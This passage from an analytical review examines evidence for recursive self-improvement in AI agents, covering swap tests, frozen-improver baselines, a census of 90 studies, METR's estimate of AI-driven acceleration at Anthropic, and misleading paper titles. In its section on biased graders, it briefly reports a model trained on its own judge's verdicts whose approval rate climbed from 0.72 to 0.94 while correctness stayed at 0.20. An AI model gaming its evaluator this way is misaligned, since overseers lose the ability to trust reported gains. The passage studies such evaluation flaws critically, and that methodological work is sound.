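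Srikanth and colleagues call their swap test an ignition test. They propose that a discovered agent should take over the loop only if it drives the loop better than the agent that produced it. In the test, the main run's step-47 agent rewrote itself in three 50-step runs, and the human-built agent rewrote that same step-47 agent in three others. The averages ended at 0.780 and 0.782, which they call inconclusive.

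The discovered agent reached its final level after roughly 20 steps and the human-built one after roughly 40, so a comparison at step 20 might have favoured the discovered agent. But three runs each are too few to establish a difference in speed, and choosing the step after seeing the curves would bias the result. The near-tie in final scores also does not show that the two improvers are equally good.

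The choice of starting agent may have made it harder to detect a difference between the improvers. By step 47 the loop had made most of its improvements, and both averages ended close to the main run's final score. If agents can't score much higher than that on the selection tasks, a better improver can only reach that score sooner. Starting from the seed agent would have left more room for the improvers to differ.

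The human-built agent is also a demanding comparison, since the discovered agent could only match it and still be a much better improver than its seed. Finding out whether the loop made its own agents better improvers would also require some runs with the seed as the improver.

A more precise test would be expensive. Suppose the final scores of repeated runs vary with standard deviation σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ, each side needs about

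n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. A difference as large as σ therefore takes about 16 runs per side, or 32 in all. The main AIDE² run took eight days for 100 steps, so 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 128 days one after another.

### Frozen-improver comparisons

The DGM and Hyperagents papers use another design, comparing the full system, whose improver can change, with a frozen version that keeps the original improver throughout. In the DGM's frozen version, the seed agent writes every edit. Both papers report that the full system did better.

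*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, the meta-agent, improves another agent that solves programming, tool-use and question-answering tasks. The meta-agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and revises its own scaffold after each round, while the task-solving agent runs on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After five rounds, the task-solving agent averaged 45.5 when the meta-agent's revisions to itself were switched off and 51.2 when they were on. Most of the difference came from programming, where it scored 56.7 without those revisions and 67.3 with them.

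This design shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, which is what someone setting up a loop needs to know. It does not show that a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same agent, because after the first few rounds the two runs are working on different agents. The changing improver may have produced an agent that any improver could easily improve further.

The result also depends on how weak the frozen improver is. The DGM's frozen run kept the seed's whole-file editor throughout, while the full run replaced it with a better one. The full run's advantage could come largely from that one change. A frozen improver with a good editor would be a stronger baseline.

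Hyperagents also tests transfer. A hyperagent combines a task agent with a meta agent that rewrites it, and the improvement loop can edit both. The experimenters moved hyperagents that had evolved in some domains to a new domain and let them continue improving. The transferred hyperagents improved more than the initial hyperagent did, which the paper presents as evidence that they had acquired general skill at improvement.

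However, as Chen and colleagues point out, the task agent moved to the new domain along with the meta agent. The experiment therefore compares g(x₂, I₂) with g(x₁, I₁), just as an ordinary run does. If the evolved task agent already records its errors in a clear format, for example, any meta agent would find that task agent easier to improve, even if it at first scored no better in the new domain than the initial task agent.

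The experiment is still good evidence that something useful carries over, and a user who plans to move the whole package may not care which part is responsible. To isolate the improver, the experimenters could pair the evolved and initial meta agents each with the initial task agent and compare the results, then repeat the comparison with the evolved task agent.

Memory can cause the same problem. In SwarmRSI, a system of research agents, later agents inherited records containing parts of solutions they could reuse on new tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the SwarmRSI comparison as a swap test either.

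### What would show compounding

Showing that improvement compounds requires a series of swap tests on the same starting agent, in which each improver beats the previous one by a larger margin than the last. The series needs at least three improvers, because two provide only one margin.

The experimenter also has to state how much each improver cost to develop. Suppose three successive improvers beat their predecessors by 1, 2 and 4 points and cost $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000. The margin doubles each time, but the gain per $10,000 is 1 point for the first two improvers and half a point for the third, so the margins are growing only because spending is growing at least as fast.

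RSIFlow comes closest to such a series. Zhang and colleagues applied five successive versions of the meta-agent to the same initial task-solving agent, whose scores averaged 37.5 across the three domains. The averages and differences below are calculated from the scores they report for each domain.

| Meta-agent | Resulting score | Gain over the initial agent | Margin over the previous meta-agent |
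|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.1 | 3.6 | – |
| After 1 round | 40.8 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| After 2 rounds | 47.8 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| After 3 rounds | 49.8 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| After 4 rounds | 51.3 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

The later meta-agents did much better than the original, but the margins did not keep growing. Nearly all of the 7-point step came from programming, where the score rose from 46.3 to 67.9. The version that produced this step was the first to retrain the agent's model instead of editing its scaffold. Choosing the right part to change is a skill in an improver, and the last version reached 68.9 on programming by editing only the scaffold. Tool use scores stayed between 30.4 and 31.8 across all versions.

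Two things weaken the series as evidence about the improver. Chen and colleagues judged that the budgets were only partly matched, and retraining a model uses different resources from editing a scaffold. The later meta-agents had also learned from a run that began with this same agent. The last version took the initial agent to 51.3, about what the full five-round run reached. That version may have become better at improving agents in general, or it may have retained what worked on this one. Testing all five versions on an agent that none of them had seen would separate these explanations.

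Chen and colleagues list one other series of this kind, in which Ishibashi and colleagues applied the improvers from three successive iterations to the same seed model. The later improvers did better, but again the budgets were only partly matched.

Tan and colleagues describe their own five-term result as compounding. They ran one series of terms with the rewritten improvers and another with the original improver, and the gap between the total gains widened every term, reaching 5.5 points. But a total gap widens whenever one side gains more, even if its advantage is shrinking. The gains in each term, which follow from the reported totals, show this:

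| Term | Rewritten improvers | Original improver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 4, average | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rewritten improvers' advantage over the original fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, but their gain rose from about 1.5 times the original's to 2 times, so the trend again depends on the choice of scale. Neither trend tests compounding, because the rewritten and original improvers started from the same agent only in term 2. By term 5, the rewritten improvers were working on an agent that averaged about 65, and the original on one that averaged about 60. The higher-scoring agent was probably harder to improve, so the falling difference does not show that the improvers stopped getting better.

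Tan and colleagues also say that their method's gains compound on six frontier models. Those models gained an average of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points over three terms. The gains add up, but each is smaller than the last, and the test did not compare different improvers.

A proper test would be much more demanding than an ordinary swap test. With three improvers, the quantity of interest is the difference between two margins:

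[g(x, I₂) − g(x, I₁)] − [g(x, I₁) − g(x, I₀)] = g(x, I₂) − 2g(x, I₁) + g(x, I₀)

With equal numbers of runs for each improver, the estimated change in the margin has three times the variance of a simple difference between two improvers. Detecting a change as large as σ would take about 47 runs of each of the three improvers, or 141 in all, compared with 32 in all for a simple difference of the same size. Detecting a large acceleration would take fewer runs, but a few dozen rounds of rising scores within a single run cannot replace them.

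### METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

A different approach is to measure a whole organization. On 5 November 2026, the AI evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The improver here is the entire laboratory, including its staff, computers and AI systems.

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. AP (2026) reported the same figure as a comparison with a year earlier. The fullest account of the numbers, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the baseline as the company's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

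The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's version of the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

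The comparison is with Anthropic's own past, so estimating what Anthropic would achieve today without AI takes a further step. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase of 1, and the current rate without that contribution would be 1.2. The added help from AI would multiply progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. For current rates of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. Researchers were already using some AI before October 2025, so a baseline with no AI would be lower still.

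The 80% figure is a judgment, because the identification problem also applies to a laboratory, whose models, computing power and staff all changed over the same period. METR's judgment is better informed than an outsider's because it had unusually good access, with about eleven weeks at the company, some fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. But readers can check only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

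Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the assessment that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A comparison between one earlier period and one later period cannot show whether it does. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year and then at 2. The next two years would add 4 units if the new speed holds, or 12 if the speed doubles again each year.

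*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding makes continued acceleration more plausible but does not measure it.

A laboratory could get closer to such a measurement by running swap tests on its own research. It could assign similar projects at random to teams using its models from October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026, giving each team the same starting code and computing budget. If each newer model sped up the work more than the one before, that would be direct evidence of compounding over that year.

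## How often published studies make the comparison their claim needs

Few published studies run a swap test, and most report only one run of their loop. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues took a census of studies of recursive self-improvement, counting how many run a swap test and comparing each study's claims with the experiments it reports.

### How the census works

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for records posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. The search returned 173 records, 106 of them from September and October. To be eligible, a study had to run an improvement loop, report an experiment on the result and claim an improvement, though the loop did not have to succeed. Most surveys, position papers, theory papers and benchmarks were ineligible, which left 114 studies. In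 90 of them, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation and are excluded from the main results.

Each study is coded on 30 items. Some record the claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and others record which experiments the paper reports. Most experiments have a strict standard and a looser one. For the final agent's score, the strict standard requires held-out tasks that were not used to choose which version to report. The looser standard also accepts a study that used some of its evaluation tasks for selection, used held-out tasks for only part of its main result, or did not explain how its evaluation tasks relate to the tasks used to develop the agent.

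| Claim or practice | Applies to | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better final agent | all 90 | Tasks unused for any selection: 54 (60%) | Some evaluation beyond the selection tasks: 81 (90%) |
| Gain beyond equal resources | all 90 | Baseline with a matched budget: 33 (37%) | Baseline with a roughly comparable or reported budget: 78 (87%) |
| Repeatable gains | all 90 | Two or more reruns with separate evaluation: 20 (22%) | Two or more runs: 23 (26%) |
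| Accumulating gains | 45 that claim them | Separate evaluation across rounds: 27 (60%) | That, or separately evaluated reruns: 31 (69%) |
| Better improver | 26 that claim one | Swap test at a matched budget: 4 (15%) | Any related comparison: 23 (88%) |

The 90% figure is a lenient count because it includes 27 studies that meet only the looser standard for the final agent. Of these, 14 also used the evaluation tasks for selection, 5 held out only part of the result and 8 did not specify. Only 6 of the 90 studies report all three stricter checks: separate evaluation across rounds, separately evaluated reruns and a baseline with a matched budget.

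Cost probably explains much of the shortage of reruns but less of the shortage of swap tests, because 23 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver already ran some experiment on it. Four of the 23 ran a swap test at a matched budget, three started both improvers from the same point without stating equal budgets, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, and nine did something else, such as freezing the evaluator. The proposed system came out ahead in 22 of the 23, and the other, STOP, had mixed results. However, most of these experiments cannot distinguish a better improver from an agent that is easier to improve.

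AIDE² is not among the four because Srikanth and colleagues do not claim a better improver, although they did run a swap test.

Studies may be getting better at evaluating the final agent on unused tasks. Of the 64 studies posted since the start of September, 66% do so, compared with 46% of the 26 earlier ones. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −3 to 40 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

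### Unused tasks with a biased grader

New tasks remove the advantage of selection, but they do not help if the grader has the same biases as the one that guided the loop. Suppose the loop's grader overrates an agent by an amount b, and the final grader shares a fraction λ of that error. Chen and colleagues show that the measured gain then exceeds the true gain, on average, by

λ × (b for the final agent − b for the seed)

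If the loop's grader overrates the seed by 2 points and the final agent by 12, and the final grader shares half of each error, then the final grader overrates them by 1 and 6 points, and the reported gain is 5 points too high.

In one cited experiment, as a model trained on its own judge's verdicts, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20. Judges built on models from other companies or research groups accepted many of the same errors, so using a different model as the final grader is not always enough.

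The choice of grader can also determine the result of a comparison with human engineering. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system that changes its own graders as it runs. Its evolved agent for writing mathematical proofs beat a human-built one when the scoring panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-built agent 4.08.

This problem mostly affects the 25 studies whose tasks are at least partly open-ended. Of these, 1 relies on human raters alone, 4 on a model judge alone and 15 on a mixture, and 5 have no separate evaluation. The census records the type of grader but not how many errors it shares with the loop's own grader.

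### How far to trust the percentages

An AI assistant read the papers and proposed the original codes. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who did not know who had given which answer, agreed with the human on 174 of the 177. By that count, the assistant was wrong on about 19% of the 900 codes.

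The assistant's errors also tended to give studies too much credit. It recorded 66% of the sampled studies as evaluating on unused tasks, but the third reader's decisions lowered that figure to 41%. Of the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, 10 (45%) evaluated on unused tasks by the final count. For the other 68 such studies, the census relies on codes that the assistant revised under clearer rules but that no human checked individually. By those codes, 44 (65%) evaluated on unused tasks, which brings the overall figure for the two groups to 60%.

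With only 22 studies, the 95% interval around 45% runs from about 27% to 65%, so the sample alone does not rule out 60%. But the assistant is known to have been too generous on this item, so the true figure is probably lower.

The figures for reruns and swap tests are more reliable. The assistant and the human agreed on reruns in 97% of the sampled studies, and the rate among the 22 studies was even lower than in the whole census (14% compared with 22%). For improver comparisons, Chen and colleagues used the codes of a second independent coder, who read every study that claimed a better improver. The main uncertainty there comes from the small number of studies, which gives the 15% figure an interval from 6% to 34%.

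### What the census leaves out

A search for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" misses work that describes a similar loop in other words. HGM, the DGM and SICA are not among the 114 studies. The DGM and SICA do appear in a comparison set of 20 well-known works that the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) chose as representative. In that set, 9 works evaluate on unused tasks, 5 report separately evaluated reruns and 4 match the baseline's budget. Of the 8 that claim a better improver, only STOP runs a swap test from identical starting points. The same gaps therefore appear outside the search, though a hand-picked set cannot show how common they are.

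The census counts reported experiments, whatever their results. A loop that fails a well-designed test counts as tested, and a control that researchers ran but left out of the paper counts as missing. A low rate of swap tests means most claims of a better improver lack the evidence they need, though they could still be true.

The census also doesn't count comparisons with human-built agents or the best available agent. A matched-budget baseline may be only repeated attempts by a weak seed, so a study could meet every strict standard in the table and still produce an agent worse than one anyone can download. The census doesn't give a rate for compounding either.

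Nobody seems to have published a reply to the census by early December 2026. Later surveys support its distinctions but don't test its percentages. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate evidence about one update, about later versions and about a revised improver. They say that crediting a gain to the improver requires a controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues likewise write in their November survey that a steady supply of better agents does not show that the ability to improve them is growing.

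### AI4AI-Bench and its baseline

*AI4AI-Bench* states plainly what its comparison can show. In each of its ten tasks, an agent has four hours to rewrite the training algorithm in a research project's code. The new code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and the baseline is the original code under the same conditions. The paper states that this comparison answers "one question only", which is whether the agent's code produces a better model than the original code. No human experts attempted the tasks, and the paper makes no claim about human performance.

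People wrote the original code, but it would be misleading to describe a win over it as beating human researchers, as a less careful paper might have. In one task, the original code shrinks a language model by removing some of its weights in a single pass, with no training afterwards. One agent added two stages of training and cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to about 13. The result is a better model, but the original method was designed to work without that training.

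The designers also score every attempt on a scale where 0.1 is the original code's result and 1.0 is the best possible one. The average was 0.166, but 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, which is worse than the original code. A paper that described only a few successful attempts would not have shown how often this happened.

Other papers vary in how clearly they state their limits. Chen and colleagues report that the Frontis-MA1 paper says its system does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement. HELIX's title describes a model and its scaffold evolving together, but its limitations section says that the researchers did not train an updated model. The census found that in 30% of the 90 studies, and in 55% of the human-coded sample, the title, abstract or introduction suggested a broader scope than the experiments tested.

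### What readers take from a title

Someone who sees only a title can easily take a stronger claim from it than the experiments support.

| Words in the title | What a reader may conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-Level Coding Agent Development" (HGM) | It programs, or builds agents, as well as a person | It scores close to one human-built agent |
| "Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" (DGM) | Improvement continues indefinitely | Its final agent is much better than a simple seed |
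| "A Self-Improving Coding Agent" (SICA) | It gets better at improving itself | Its later versions beat its seed on the selection tasks |
| "Recursive Self-Improvement of AI Research Agents" (AIDE²) | Each version is better at making the next | Its final agent beats its seed and matches a good human-built agent |

The 90 studies differ in what the "self" in "self-improving" refers to. In 52, the loop changes part of the system that runs it, such as its model or scaffold. In 25, the loop changes a component that the system later uses, and in 13 it improves something separate from the system.

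"Recursive" has at least two meanings. In the weaker one, a system revises part of its own improvement process and then uses the revised version, whether or not it works better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls this weaker meaning "mechanistic" and reserves the highest of its four evidence levels for improvers that have passed a controlled test. In the stronger meaning, the system must get better at improving. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which each system in a series must help build a successor that is better at improving than it is. Some readers expect at least the stronger meaning. A commenter on the forum post *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI* objected that its method was only "iterative" because the ability to self-improve did not improve.

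All 90 studies call their systems recursively self-improving, but only 26 claim that the system became better at making improvements. A reader who assumes this stronger meaning would credit the other 64 with a claim they do not make.

The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) observes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that results like those of AIDE² easily leave people feeling that AI has begun to build itself, although the company behind AIDE² claims only the first of three levels of recursive self-improvement. A literature review from November, *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes AIDE² as an agent that edits its own code. The review leaves open whether the agent's improvement "compounds indefinitely beyond bounded benchmarks". But in the main run a human-built agent edited a different, simpler agent, and nobody has shown that the improvement compounds even on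 bounded benchmarks.

Papers published since the census need the same careful reading. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports "sustained recursive improvement within the studied runs". In its system, each accepted version of an agent carries out the next round of improvement. The main evidence is a run in which accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 82% to 85% and then 88%. The starting agent made the first update, so only the second gain of 3 points is recursive, and it is no larger than the first. Over the same run, the agent's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

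In another run, where the agent chose its own direction, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 8 points. The starting agent wrote the only update accepted in that run, so none of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself.
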